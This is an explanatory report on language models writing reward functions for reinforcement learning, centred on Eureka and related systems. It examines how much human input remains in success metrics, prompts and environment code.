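# How Much Human Specification Remains When Language Models Design Rewards

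## How a language model writes and revises a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game character, by trial and error. At each step the agent acts in its environment, and code called the reward function gives it a number. Training changes the agent to increase the total. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Training algorithms work the same way whatever the numbers stand for, so somebody has to write a reward function that gives high scores to the behaviour they want. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to do much of this writing, and they often describe the process as automatic.

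The obvious reward for a robot arm learning to open a kitchen drawer is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. But an untrained arm moves almost at random and hardly ever opens the drawer, so it receives a long run of zeros and learns nothing from them. The usual remedy is shaping, which gives the arm a little credit for moving its hand towards the handle, a little for gripping it, and more as the drawer slides out. But if gripping earns a lot of credit and pulling risks losing the grip, the arm may learn to hold the handle without pulling. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the rewards they ended up with were suboptimal.

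The reward trains the policy and can give partial credit, but the person who wants the drawer open will judge the trained arm by whether it opens the drawer. The fitness function, written F, measures this. In the drawer task that Ma and colleagues took from a standard robotics simulator, F returns 1 if the drawer has moved by more than 0.39 and 0 if it has not. A hand-written test of this kind, made for one task, is called a success metric.

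### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this separation into an optimisation problem. In the notation of later papers, the task is to find

R* = arg max over R of E[F(A(R))]

Here R is a candidate reward function, A is the learning procedure that trains a policy on R, F scores the trained policy, and E averages over randomness. The formula does not require R to resemble F.

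Singh and colleagues' experiment shows how much the best reward function can differ from the fitness measure. An agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains one point of fitness for each time step when it is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. An exhaustive search of 3,240 reward functions found that the best one penalised thirst: a hungry agent received −0.05 when it was also thirsty and −0.01 when it was not. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst had some such penalty. The size of the penalty mattered, because rewards that made drinking too attractive led the agent to drink plenty but eat too little.

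In that paper F stood for evolutionary fitness. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) instead uses F to measure the designer's own goals, and treats the agent's reward as another setting the designer can choose. In one test, a simulated bird hunts worms in three dead-end corridors and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The designer's measure is the number of worms eaten. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the bird had not tried recently, and tuned its weight separately for each planning depth. The bonus helped short-sighted birds a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would. It made no improvement over the plain worm count for a bird that could plan eight steps ahead, which is enough to reach a worm from anywhere.

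In this framework, a shaped reward R exists only to help a limited learner, and the fitness function F captures everything the designer cares about. This report uses "value information" to mean information about what should be achieved and in what manner, as opposed to know-how about achieving it. If F is complete, a language model that writes R contributes only know-how. But real fitness functions are seldom complete. The drawer test passes both an arm that yanks the drawer open and an arm that slides it open gently. Where F doesn't distinguish between behaviors, the terms in R can determine which one the arm learns.

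### Eureka's loop

Eureka, built by researchers at NVIDIA and three American universities, uses a language model that writes code to design rewards. Its inputs are a task description in ordinary language, the environment context (the part of the simulator's source code that defines what a reward function can refer to), the fitness function F and a few general prompts. For the drawer, the description is "To open the cabinet door". The simulator also includes a reward that human experts wrote for the same task. This reward is not given to the model and serves as the standard of comparison.

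The model then writes 16 reward programs, independently of one another. Ma and colleagues chose a batch because single attempts often crash; with 16, every environment they tried yielded at least one program that ran in the first round. One reward that the search found for the drawer adds up three terms:

1/(1 + 20g) + e^(−20(l + r)) + e^(20x)

where g is the distance from the robot's grasp point to the handle, l and r are the distances from its two fingers to the handle, and x is how far the drawer has opened. With the drawer shut the last term equals 1, and each of the other two can pay up to 1 as well, so reaching and gripping are worth the arm's while. At the success threshold of 0.39 the last term comes to roughly 2,400 and swamps everything else. It is a sensible design, and it worked: the policy beat one trained on the bare success test by about twelve times the margin between the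 expert reward and that same test. It also contains no term for how hard the arm pulls.

Next, Eureka trains one policy on each program that runs and scores the results with F. It keeps only the highest-scoring program. At this stage, the model receives F's scores but not its code.

A score alone does not show which term in the reward helped. Eureka therefore has the model write each reward as a sum of named components, records each component's value at intervals during training, and puts these values in a text summary with the values of F. Ma and colleagues call this summary reward reflection. It is followed by fixed instructions on how to read it. For instance, if a component hardly changes during training, the model should consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. When Ma and colleagues reduced the summary to the values of F, the average normalised score fell by 28.6% on the nine tasks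 where they tested this.

In one actual round, the task was to make a simulated hand turn an object to a target orientation. The first reward had a single component, which grew as the object neared its target. In the summary, this component climbed from 0.03 to about 0.3 and then stayed almost flat, while F, which here counts consecutive successes, rose from 0 to a peak of 9.29. The model kept the component and added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. The new reward scored 10.43.

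The penalty does not match the model's explanation of it. Above a threshold speed of 5, it equals e^(−10(speed − 5)), which is largest just past the threshold and practically zero by a speed of 6, so a fast-spinning object is barely penalized. No step in the loop checks the code against the explanation. A reward is kept if F goes up. Each candidate gets only one training run during the search, so some of the rise in F from 9.29 to 10.43 may be luck.

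The surviving program and its summary go back to the model, which writes 16 new variants. The prompt omits earlier attempts. Each search ends after five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task, producing 400 candidate programs for each task. Each search took less than a day on one machine with eight graphics processors.

In 2023, Ma and colleagues tested Eureka with an early version of GPT-4 on 29 simulated tasks involving ten kinds of robot. They report that its rewards outperformed the expert ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The body of the paper more carefully describes Eureka's rewards as at or above human level on all nine tasks from one benchmark and on 15 of 20 from the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the headline figure seems to include ties. For the average, they capped each task's score at three times the expert's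 margin over the bare success metric, because a few tasks, including the drawer, would otherwise have dominated it. The result is still impressive, since the experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks.

Most later systems follow this structure. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, implements 14 published methods in one code base and divides the loop into five stages: generating rewards, screening them for errors, training policies, evaluating the policies and selecting which rewards to revise. In one Eureka round on a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight rewards from the same prompt, all of them valid code. The best reward produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded, so the outcome depends heavily on how rewards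 are selected. Eureka selects them using the benchmark's own score, which makes it a supervised search. An unsupervised search does not use that score; *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), for example, assumes that F is unavailable during the search.

### The older route: inferring rewards from behaviour

Before language models could write reward code, the main alternative to writing it by hand was inverse reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines this as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) motivates the method with the example of driving, which an expert can demonstrate but would struggle to write down as a trade-off between everything that good driving involves. For the drawer, a person would guide the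 arm through the motion several times, and an algorithm would look for a reward function under which those motions score highest.

But many rewards fit the same motions. If the person pulled slowly, they may have been protecting the glasses inside, or they may just have been slow. *Masked IRL* (2025) points out that demonstrations in general show how to do a task but not what matters in it, and supplements them with spoken-style instructions. The two approaches can also be combined, as in *GRACE* (2025), where a language model writes reward code that has to account for demonstrations.

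Ma and colleagues contrast Eureka with this tradition because expert demonstrations are expensive and may not exist. Eureka does avoid that expense, but demonstrations were also how people conveyed what they wanted. Eureka's loop uses no demonstrations, so information about what people want has to come from the description, F and the other inputs, or the model itself.

### What "automatic" leaves out

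NVIDIA announced Eureka in October 2023 as a system that "autonomously writes reward algorithms". The Eureka paper's conclusion credits the system with human-level rewards "without any task-specific prompt engineering or human intervention". But in an appendix on limitations, Ma and colleagues write that Eureka needs a fitness function that humans can easily define, and that some behaviour, such as running with a stable gait, is hard to express in one.

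The two statements are compatible only if "intervention" means changing the loop while it runs, which nobody does. People had already written F, the simulator and the task description before the first prompt. A better search could not have changed this, because the reward design problem takes F as given. Even with a perfect solution, somebody would still have to decide what counts as an open drawer. How much human specification remains therefore depends on the inputs, which vary between systems. People can enter the loop at the following points.

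| Point of entry | What people supply | In Eureka's main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Success metric | A test that scores each trained policy | The benchmark's own metric for each task |
| Environment code and state variables | The quantities a reward can refer to | Simulator source code, trimmed by a script |
| Prompts, templates and example rewards | The task description, general advice, sometimes sample code | One description per task; the same advice for all |
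| Comments and preferences between rounds | Criticism of a policy, or a choice between two | None; a separate experiment used comments |
| Model judge in place of the metric | Instructions and evidence for the judge | None |
| Training setup and method development | The learning algorithm, its settings and the design of the loop | Existing settings, tuned to the expert rewards |

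## The hand-written success metric that chooses between rewards

The success metric is usually the shortest thing people contribute to the loop. Ma and colleagues took theirs from two published benchmarks: nine tasks from Isaac Gym, a robotics simulator, and 20 from a collection in which two simulated human-like hands must work together. An appendix to the Eureka paper lists the fitness function F for all 29 tasks. Most fit on one line, and Eureka uses F for almost every decision it makes.

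### What the metrics measure

Eight of the 29 give an idea of the range.

| Task | Task description, shortened | What F returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Keep the pole upright | How long it stays up |
| Four-rotor drone | Hover near a fixed position | Minus the distance to that position |
| Four-legged robot | Follow target velocities | Minus the sum of the velocity errors |
| Humanoid | Run as fast as possible | Progress made in each step |
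| Robot hand | Turn an object to a target orientation | Number of successes in a row, each with a rotation error below 0.1 |
| Robot arm | Open the cabinet door | 1 if it is open by more than 0.39, otherwise 0 |
| Two hands, kettle | Pour water from the kettle into a bucket | 1 if the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, otherwise 0 |
| Two hands, two blocks | Push each block to its goal | 1 if both arrive, 0.5 if only the left one does, otherwise 0 |

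For the pole, the drone, the four-legged robot and the humanoid, F rises with every small improvement. The cabinet and the two-handed tasks use thresholds, so a policy that falls just short scores the same as one that never moves. Ma and colleagues describe all 20 two-handed metrics as binary, and 19 are, but the block-pushing metric also awards half a point for the left block. A policy that delivers only the right block scores zero. Eureka optimises the metric as written, whether this asymmetry is deliberate or a coding mistake.

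Short metrics also leave a lot out. In the kettle task, the simulator represents water with small balls, but F only checks that the spout is close to the bucket and doesn't count the balls that land in it. One Eureka reward reached a success rate of 0.91 on this task, which means the spout usually got near the bucket but doesn't show whether the water went in.

People also chose the thresholds for success. The single hand has to bring its object within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target. When two hands rotate a cup, any error under 0.785 radians (45 degrees) counts as success.

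Even the choice of formula can change which policy scores higher. For the drone, Eureka's F is minus the distance d to the target. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), which presents a training method for shaped rewards, scores the same drone task with 1/(1 + d²). Both formulas are highest when the drone is exactly on target. Suppose that under a steady policy all the simulated drones hover 1 metre off target, while under an erratic policy half are exactly on target and half are 2.5 metres away. With Eureka's formula, the steady policy averages −1 and the erratic one −1.25, so the steady policy wins. With the other formula, the averages are 0.50 and 0.57, so the erratic policy wins, which matters to anyone who wants a drone that never strays far.

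### Where F enters the loop

Eureka uses F to pick the winner of each round and to decide which program to store as the best so far, so a bad late round cannot replace a better program found earlier.

The feedback text also gives the model F's value at ten points during training, along with its maximum, mean and minimum. The fixed instructions give F more weight than the other numbers. If one reward component stays flat, the model should change only that component, but if the success rates stay near zero, it "must rewrite the entire reward function".

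In a side experiment on the kettle task, for example, Ma and colleagues started the search from the reference reward, the human-written one supplied with the benchmark. The success metric F was 0.00 at all ten checkpoints. The model's reply cited these zeros, and its revised reward rescaled the terms for the distance between hands and handles and multiplied the term for bringing the spout to the bucket by five. The success rate rose from 0.11 with the reference reward to 0.91 with the revised one.

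F also determines the point in training at which a policy is judged. In the published logs, a reward's score is the highest F reached during its training run. The first reward for the single hand scored 9.29 at its peak, but F had fallen to 8.83 by the last checkpoint. For the final results, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each reward, took the highest F from ten checkpoints of each policy, and averaged the five scores. Under this rule, a policy that learned to open the drawer and then forgot how would keep its best score. The same rule applies to every method they compared, so it favours none of them by design. But anyone who wanted to use one of these policies would need F again to find the good checkpoint.

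Most of the reported results are for the best of the five separate searches, and F is also used to pick that search and then to score it. A normalised score of 0 means performing no better than a policy trained with F itself as the reward, and 1 means matching the reference reward.

Machine learning researchers normally choose a model on one set of data and grade it on another. The five new training runs guard against luck in a similar way, because a program that won through one fortunate run will probably do worse when Eureka trains on it again. Nothing similar guards against a mistake in F, because Eureka uses the same F to choose the program and to grade it.

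### How much a choice can convey

One way to measure F's contribution is to count the bits of information in the choices made with it. Picking one program out of 16 takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, equivalent to four yes-or-no answers, so five rounds take 20 bits. Picking the best of the five round winners adds log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, for a total of about 22. Choosing among five searches adds another 2.3.

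This is very little information. Three letters of ordinary text take 24 bits to store, and a reward program runs to hundreds of characters. The figure is also a maximum, because a choice conveys the full 4 bits only if all 16 programs run and each is equally likely to win, and choices made after the winning round don't affect the final program. So by this measure, nearly everything in the finished reward function comes from the model and its prompt.

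But the count covers only the choices. The values of F in the feedback text also carry information, and may carry more of it. A success rate printed to two decimals can take 101 values, which is 6.7 bits, so ten checkpoints could carry up to 67 bits in a single round. The real figure is much lower because neighbouring checkpoints tend to be similar, but even ten readings of "0.00" give the model information that the choice of a winner could not.

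The number of bits also doesn't measure how much a choice matters. Whether a door should end up open or closed is a single bit, but if someone gets it wrong, the other 21 bits will help the search find a highly effective reward for the wrong behaviour. Eureka's benchmark contains a very similar case.

### Four doors and their descriptions

Four of the two-handed tasks involve a pair of doors, each with a handle. F measures the distance between the two handles, which is large when the doors are open and small when they are shut. Each task is named for what the hands should do, but the description that Ma and colleagues print for it gives the opposite action.

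| Task name | Description given to the model | Printed success test | Benchmark's own reward pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorOpenOutward | Close an open door | Handles less than 0.5 apart | Handles far apart |
| DoorOpenInward | Close an open door | Handles more than 0.5 apart | Handles far apart |
| DoorCloseInward | Open a closed door | Handles less than 0.5 apart | Handles close together |
| DoorCloseOutward | Open a closed door | Handles less than 0.5 apart | Handles close together |

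The last column comes from the benchmark's code and shows what its designers intended. Once the fingers are near the handles, the reward includes twice the gap between the handles in both Open tasks and 1 minus twice the gap in both Close tasks. So the task names are right, but all four descriptions are wrong.

The benchmark's documentation describes the tasks in pairs, with wording like "a closed/opened door to be opened/closed", and lists the Open task first. Somebody seems to have split each pair and given each task the other one's half. The split versions still contain the phrase "both these two environments", which supports this explanation. Ma and colleagues say they used official descriptions where they could, so the mistake may be older than Eureka.

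The test for DoorOpenOutward matches the faulty description but contradicts both the task's name and the benchmark's reward. If the doors start closed, as the name implies, a policy that never touched them would pass the test as printed. The hands would also be rewarded by the reference reward for pulling the doors apart but penalized for it under F, making the comparison with human experts meaningless on this task. The inequality sign is more likely a misprint, though the published appendix doesn't settle it.

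For the other three tasks, the description and F conflict, and F decides which reward is kept. In DoorCloseInward, the description tells the model to get a closed door open. Suppose the model writes 16 rewards for a wide gap between the handles. The trained hands leave the doors open, and every candidate scores zero. The feedback contains success rates near zero and an instruction to start again. Eventually one candidate rewards a narrow gap and its policy passes the test. The next round builds on that program, since no step in the loop compares it with the description.

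F therefore steers the search. The description still affects what the model proposes, so a wrong one can waste rounds. If none of the 80 programs in a search tried closing the doors, F would have nothing useful to select. Each description does begin with the task's name, which gives the model one correct hint. Ma and colleagues report no runs with corrected descriptions, so nobody knows how much the mix-up hurt the results.

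Other researchers have since copied these descriptions. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (2024) corrects the two Open tasks, where the hands should now pull the doors apart, but keeps the faulty text for the two Close tasks and the doubtful test for DoorOpenOutward. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) repeats the reversed descriptions almost word for word. Such a mistake is easy to overlook when F chooses between rewards. If F had contained the same mistake, the hands would have learned the wrong behavior and the paper would have reported a high success rate.

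### What the ablations removed

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. Ma and colleagues report two that are relevant to F.

The Eureka paper tests whether repeated rounds matter by having the model write 32 programs in a single round, as many as Eureka normally writes in two. On both benchmarks, the best of the 32 did worse than Eureka after its second round. The paper concludes that the evolutionary search is "indispensable" for the final performance, but the comparison shows less than that. It covers only two of the five rounds and doesn't show how 80 first attempts would have fared against the full search. In the second round, the model also has both a winning program to build on and a feedback text to read, and either could explain the gain.

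The search that the ablation removed may be better described as greedy than as evolutionary. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025), whose system *REvolve* also evolves reward programs, call Eureka a greedy search because it develops only the best candidate and discards the rest. They worry that such a search settles on a solution too early. A program with one excellent term and one badly scaled term can lose a round on F, and the excellent term is then lost unless the model happens to write it again. REvolve keeps a population of programs and can combine parts of two parents. Because a greedy search does not return to the programs it rejects, it is important that F ranks them correctly.

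The other ablation kept the rounds but left only the values of F in the feedback, which produced the 28.6% fall in the average score. The loss was larger on tasks with many moving parts. Ma and colleagues averaged this result over separate searches, whereas elsewhere they report the best one, so the figure describes a typical search.

Both experiments kept the hand-written metric F, which picked the best of the 32 programs and remained in the shortened feedback. The ablations therefore measure what repeated rounds and component statistics add to a search that already has such a metric. Measuring what F itself adds would require picking winners at random or by some other standard, and the Eureka paper reports no such run. The 2026 benchmark of 14 methods did compare different standards, and found that a fitness based on task success helps across methods.

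### Recognising success and guiding an agent to it

Eureka's heavy dependence on F raises the question of how much human work it saves. Hazra and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg dilemma" because a person who can design a good fitness measure could arguably design a good reward function just as easily. In that case, the language model would be automating a step that was not the main difficulty.

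For some tasks this is about right. The four-legged robot's F is minus the sum of two velocity errors. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* prints the reference reward for the same robot, which puts each of those errors through an exponential, weights it, and includes a small penalty for motor torque, so whoever wrote F had already written most of the reward. Balancing a pole is simpler still, because F measures how long the pole stays up, and a reward of one point per step adds up to exactly that duration. Ma and colleagues' results fit this, since an earlier system that fills in hand-made reward templates was comparable to Eureka on the pole but fell far behind on tasks with many joints.

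The torque penalty has no counterpart in F. It may reflect know-how about training, if gentler movements are easier to learn, and it may also reflect a wish to spare the motors. Whatever the reason for including it, a Eureka search would keep such a term only if it improved velocity tracking.

The reply to the objection is that recognising success is often much easier than guiding an agent to it. F only has to judge a finished policy. A reward has to give useful numbers to an agent that is still flailing about at random, and it has to go on being useful as the agent improves. The cabinet's F is a single comparison. Its reference reward has six weighted terms:

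- the distance from the gripper to the handle
- how well the gripper lines up with the handle
- a bonus for having one finger above the handle and one below
- the distance of each finger from the handle
- how far the drawer has come out
- a penalty for large actions

The formula then adds a bonus for opening the drawer. Each of the six terms needs a weight, and the weights are hard to get right. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* trained policies in the ordinary way on the task score plus the shaped terms, and the results for the cabinet, a robot hand and a four-legged "ant" were all sensitive to the weight on the shaped terms.

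The preprint of Hazra and colleagues' own paper, *REvolve* (2024), contains a similar case, a human-written reward for a robot hand that has to turn a handle and open a door. Three of the reward's four parts depend on the palm's distance from the handle, the door's angle and the speed of the joints, and the fourth adds a series of bonuses as the door swings wider. Together they contain ten hand-set numbers, whereas the success test has one, since it requires only that the door open past 1.35 radians (about 77 degrees).

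For tasks with a single outcome that a simulator can measure, the objection is mostly wrong. It is much stronger where success means a trade-off, as in driving, which Hazra and colleagues have in mind. Two of the reward programs that GPT-4 wrote for them give up to 1 point for keeping a good speed, but one deducts 1 point for a collision and the other deducts 100. To choose between them with a written metric, somebody would have to decide how much risk of a crash to accept for a given gain in speed, and could then put the same figures straight into the reward. Running has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the humanoid's F measures only progress and there are fast ways of moving forward that nobody would call a good run.

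Even here, Hazra and colleagues argue that people can judge behaviour they could not describe in code, and they use human ratings in place of Eureka's F. This concedes half of the reply. In driving, recognition is still easier than guidance, but people lack a way to write down what they recognise.

Satellite routing falls between the drawer and the car. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo, 2026) simulates 140 satellites in low orbit that pass data packets to one another. Each satellite selects which neighbour gets a packet next while the network keeps moving. A language model writes the reward for these decisions and revises it after each training run. F is goodput, the amount of data that reaches its destination per second.

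Goodput is easy to measure, but it is much harder to judge whether a single hop by one packet was a good choice, because the packet may be several hops from its destination and the queues ahead of it keep changing. The reward that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ranks each neighbour against the others by data rate and by progress per unit of time, compares the queue with the best service available, and penalises every hop as well as packets that bounce back and forth. Not all of these details can be inferred from the word "goodput", so this example supports the reply well.

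F has a further job in this system, because it decides when to stop. The search ends as soon as a candidate beats the goodput of the reward that human experts wrote for the simulator. Casas and colleagues describe the result as free of manual reward engineering, but the experts' reward sets the bar that the search has to clear. Both language models they tried cleared it by the third attempt, after training runs that covered 0.2 seconds of simulated time. They then trained new agents for a full second and tested them for 12 seconds without further learning, with these averages over ten runs:

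| Reward written by | Goodput (Mbps) | Delay (ms) | Path length relative to the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1,452 | 85.7 | 1.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,410 | 85.1 | 1.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,324 | 88.4 | 1.57 |

Both rewards beat the experts in the search but did worse than them in the longer test, by 3% and 9%. These gaps are smaller than the usual variation between runs, so they may be noise, but the wins that ended the search may be noise too. Even a metric that measures the right thing can lead to a bad choice of reward if it covers too short a stretch of behaviour, and people also chose the length of that stretch.

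Choosing goodput as the success metric also favors some uses of the network over others. During the one-second training runs, GPT-5.4's reward had the highest goodput at most checkpoints, but it sent packets by longer routes. That trade-off would suit someone downloading a film but might not suit someone on a video call. Casas and colleagues leave stopping rules that combine several objectives to future work. Somebody writing such a rule will have to decide how much delay to accept for an extra megabit per second.

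## The environment code and state variables shown to the model

Eureka's drawer reward uses three distances and the drawer's position. The language model did not have to work out how to measure any of them, because the simulator's developers had already written code that tracks the gripper, the fingers and the drawer, and had named each quantity so that other code can use it. A reward function runs inside the simulator, so it can use only quantities prepared in this way. Ma and colleagues make this a rule in their prompt, where they tell the model to use only attributes of the environment's code as inputs and to introduce new ones "under no circumstance".

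The model can compute new quantities from the variables it gets, such as a distance from two positions, but only if those variables determine them. If the simulator exposes only the drawer's current position, not its speed or the force on the handle, a Eureka reward cannot distinguish a gentle pull from a yank, even if the task description clearly specifies a gentle one.

### Eureka's humanoid, line by line

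The code shown to the model can also contain information about the goal. Ma and colleagues use a script that reduces each simulator's source code to the part that computes observations. They did this to save money, fit the model's context limit and avoid leaking the simulation's internals. The script leaves out the reward code. For the humanoid, whose task description is "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", the remaining code does the following.

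| Step in the code | What it computes | Physics or goal |
|---|---|---|
| Slice `root_states` into four parts | The torso's position, rotation, velocity and spin | Physics |
| `to_target = targets - torso_position` | The arrow from the torso to a target | Goal |
| `to_target[:, 2] = 0` | The same arrow with the height difference removed | Goal |
| Copy `potentials` | The potential from the previous step | Goal |
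| Recompute `potentials` | Minus the distance to the target, divided by the time step | Goal |
| `compute_heading_and_up` | How upright the torso is and how directly it faces the target | Both |
| `compute_rot` | Velocities relative to the body, its tilt, and its angle to the target | Both |
| Assemble `obs` | The 108 numbers that the policy receives | Both |

Let d be the horizontal distance to the target and Δt the length of a time step. The code stores −d/Δt for the current step and for the previous one. Subtracting the old value from the new one gives

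(d_before − d_now)/Δt

which is the speed at which the robot approaches the target. If the robot gets from 10 metres to 9.9 metres away in 0.02 seconds, its potential rises from −500 to −495, and the difference of 5 means 5 metres per second. F for this task measures progress in each step, which Ma and colleagues elsewhere describe as forward velocity. So a single subtraction between two variables in the prompt yields what F measures, apart from a possible constant factor. The name is a further hint, because reward designers use "potential" for a quantity whose increase earns the agent a reward.

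The policy does not receive the potentials. The last step in the table lists all of its inputs, from joint angles to contact forces, and these account for all 108 numbers. The observation function computes the potentials and passes them on, most likely to the reward code that is missing from the script.

The model did not necessarily use the variables it was shown. In one humanoid search that Ma and colleagues print in part, the second-round reward was e^v + e^h, where v is the velocity along the simulator's x-axis and h is the height of the torso, and it reached an F of 3.79. The third-round reward flattened both terms and added a penalty for large actions, and F rose to 4.37. The task description mentions no direction, so the model had assumed that "forward" means along x. The scores suggest that this was about right, but the model could have used the `targets` variable instead of guessing.

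Ma and colleagues report no search with the potentials deleted, so it is unclear how much the potentials helped. The information was partly redundant in their experiments because F selected the rewards. It becomes important when researchers remove F, because a search that is given this observation code still has access to a nearly complete statement of the goal.

### Sorting physics from goals

One way to sort the contents of environment code is by whether each line would still make sense if the robot had a different task. The torso's velocity has the same meaning whether the robot should run, jump or sit down, but a target position is meaningful only once somebody has decided where the robot should go.

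Some variables are harder to classify. The torso's uprightness can be measured without reference to any task, but a developer who computes it probably expects it to matter for running. After experiments with human-written starting rewards, Ma and colleagues similarly hypothesise that human designers generally know which state variables are relevant but are less good at designing rewards with them. If that's right, a list of variables contains a good part of what the designers knew about the task, even without the formula that combined them.

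### Context written for the model

Eureka's context takes almost no extra work, since the developers wrote the simulator code for other purposes. In other systems, people write the context specially. In *TEXT2REWARD*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) have experts describe each environment as a hierarchy of Python classes, with typed attributes and comments in ordinary language. They argue that this is more general than a list or table of variables, and that language models have seen a lot of similar code in training. They also supply helper functions, such as one for distances between sets of points, and explain the inputs and outputs. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on rewards written by GPT-4 did about as well as those trained on expert rewards, or better.

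The way experts describe an object limits what a reward can require of it. Xie and colleagues adapted the earlier system that fills in reward templates, but it worked on only two tasks in one of their benchmarks. Its templates treat an object as a single point, whereas the simulator represents something like an office chair as a cloud of points on its surface. A reward based only on the chair's centre can't direct a robot to a particular part of the chair.

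*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* shows the model a list of variables instead of source code, and reports that its developers put effort into naming and commenting them. This is human work on the prompt, even though nobody writes a reward.

Field, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Touch*, found that Eureka's original prompt worked poorly in a larger environment. In their task, a robot hand with touch sensors in its four fingertips must keep turning an object without dropping it. The environment has more than 70 variables, while they estimate that the Eureka examples have about ten. Language models often produced syntax errors or mixed up the variables' types. Field and colleagues therefore added to the prompt a function signature (the opening lines of the reward function) that lists the name and type of every available variable.

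Much of that signature is about the goal. Nine variable names begin with "goal", and three more variables hold the difference between the object's current pose and the desired one. Another counts "good" contacts, where the object touches a fingertip within a range of angles that somebody chose. Any model looking for something to reward could take the word "good" as a hint.

Field and colleagues say that Eureka adds a fixed success bonus to whatever reward the model writes. Their second change was to turn this bonus into a variable that the model can scale, together with a penalty for ending an episode early. The model still can't see the code that decides when the bonus is due, but it doesn't need to, because the variable already contains the result. The human-written success test therefore becomes part of the generated reward.

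The experiment tested four versions of the prompt with five language models. Each combination produced 100 reward functions in short training runs. The best of these then went through five full training runs, and the table gives the highest number of complete rotations per episode. The human-designed reward reached 4.92.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
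|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Eureka prompt | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| With signature | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| With scalable bonus and penalty | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| With both | 5.46 | 5.38 | 5.48 | 5.41 | 5.08 |

The signature did not help without the scalable bonus and penalty. With them, three models succeeded only when given the signature, and the other two did about as well without it. Each cell is based on a single selected reward, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.2 and 5 rotations is too large to dismiss.

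The models' best rewards used only a small part of the list, between 5 and 12 variables, whereas the human-designed reward used 66. Choosing those few is a real contribution, though the prompt offered some help. Its observation code includes the call that computes the success bonus, whose inputs include the marker points of both the object and the goal, along with a "success tolerance". Field and colleagues remark that DeepSeek-R1 measured the object's pose with a set of marker points, much as F does, without ever seeing F, but those points were already in the prompt.

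### Taking variables away

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how much a variable matters by removing it. The experiment used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds where an agent has to find keys, open doors and reach goals. The reward functions can read short descriptions of what has just happened, such as the agent opening a door. Wang and colleagues deleted these event descriptions from both the prompt and the running environment. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards and had up to three rounds to refine them. Each condition had five random seeds, and the model generated new rewards for each one.

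| Task | Success with event descriptions | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey: fetch a key, open a door, reach the goal | 96.6% (standard deviation 7.1) | 94.4% |
| KeyCorridor: find a key along a corridor of rooms | 55.2% (standard deviation 41.0) | 86.8% |

The loss of 2.2 points on DoorKey is well within the noise. Chance explains the gain of 31.6 points on KeyCorridor at least as well as Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the descriptions led the model to write over-specific reward logic. KeyCorridor with event descriptions averaged 86.7% over ten seeds in their main experiment but 55.2% in this test, which used five of those ten seeds. That difference is about as large as the supposed effect. With a standard deviation of 41 points across five runs, the average has a standard error of about 18 points.

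The test also left useful information in place. The reward function could still read the agent's position, the object it was carrying and the number of steps taken. When the carried object changes from nothing to a key, the agent has picked up the key, and no description is needed to see that. The goal was still available too, because each generated function receives the environment's own reward for finishing the task as an input. Wang and colleagues print one function that copies this reward and adds bonuses for intermediate steps. They conclude that their method needs some structured, meaningful interface but does not depend on any one field.

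The documentation's accuracy seems to matter more than its richness. With a brief prompt, models sometimes confused the numbers that stand for actions or referred to fields that did not exist. When Wang and colleagues documented every action and field, these errors disappeared from all the reward functions they evaluated, across three language models.

Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka without descriptive variable names. They ran it on a humanoid in another simulator, MuJoCo, whose code packs all the observations into one array of 376 numbers. A reward there has to refer to entry 22, for example, instead of a variable called `velocity`. Eureka's reward scored 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official human-written one. The test covered only one task, and the paper doesn't report the spread of scores.

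The array does have a long comment explaining its contents, and Eureka showed this comment to the model. According to the comment, entry 22 is the torso's velocity in the x direction. F is also forward velocity here, so the comment describes essentially the quantity that F measures. The experiment is good evidence that Eureka can handle an awkward code format, but it does not test whether the model needs explanations of the variables.

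### Letting the model design the observations

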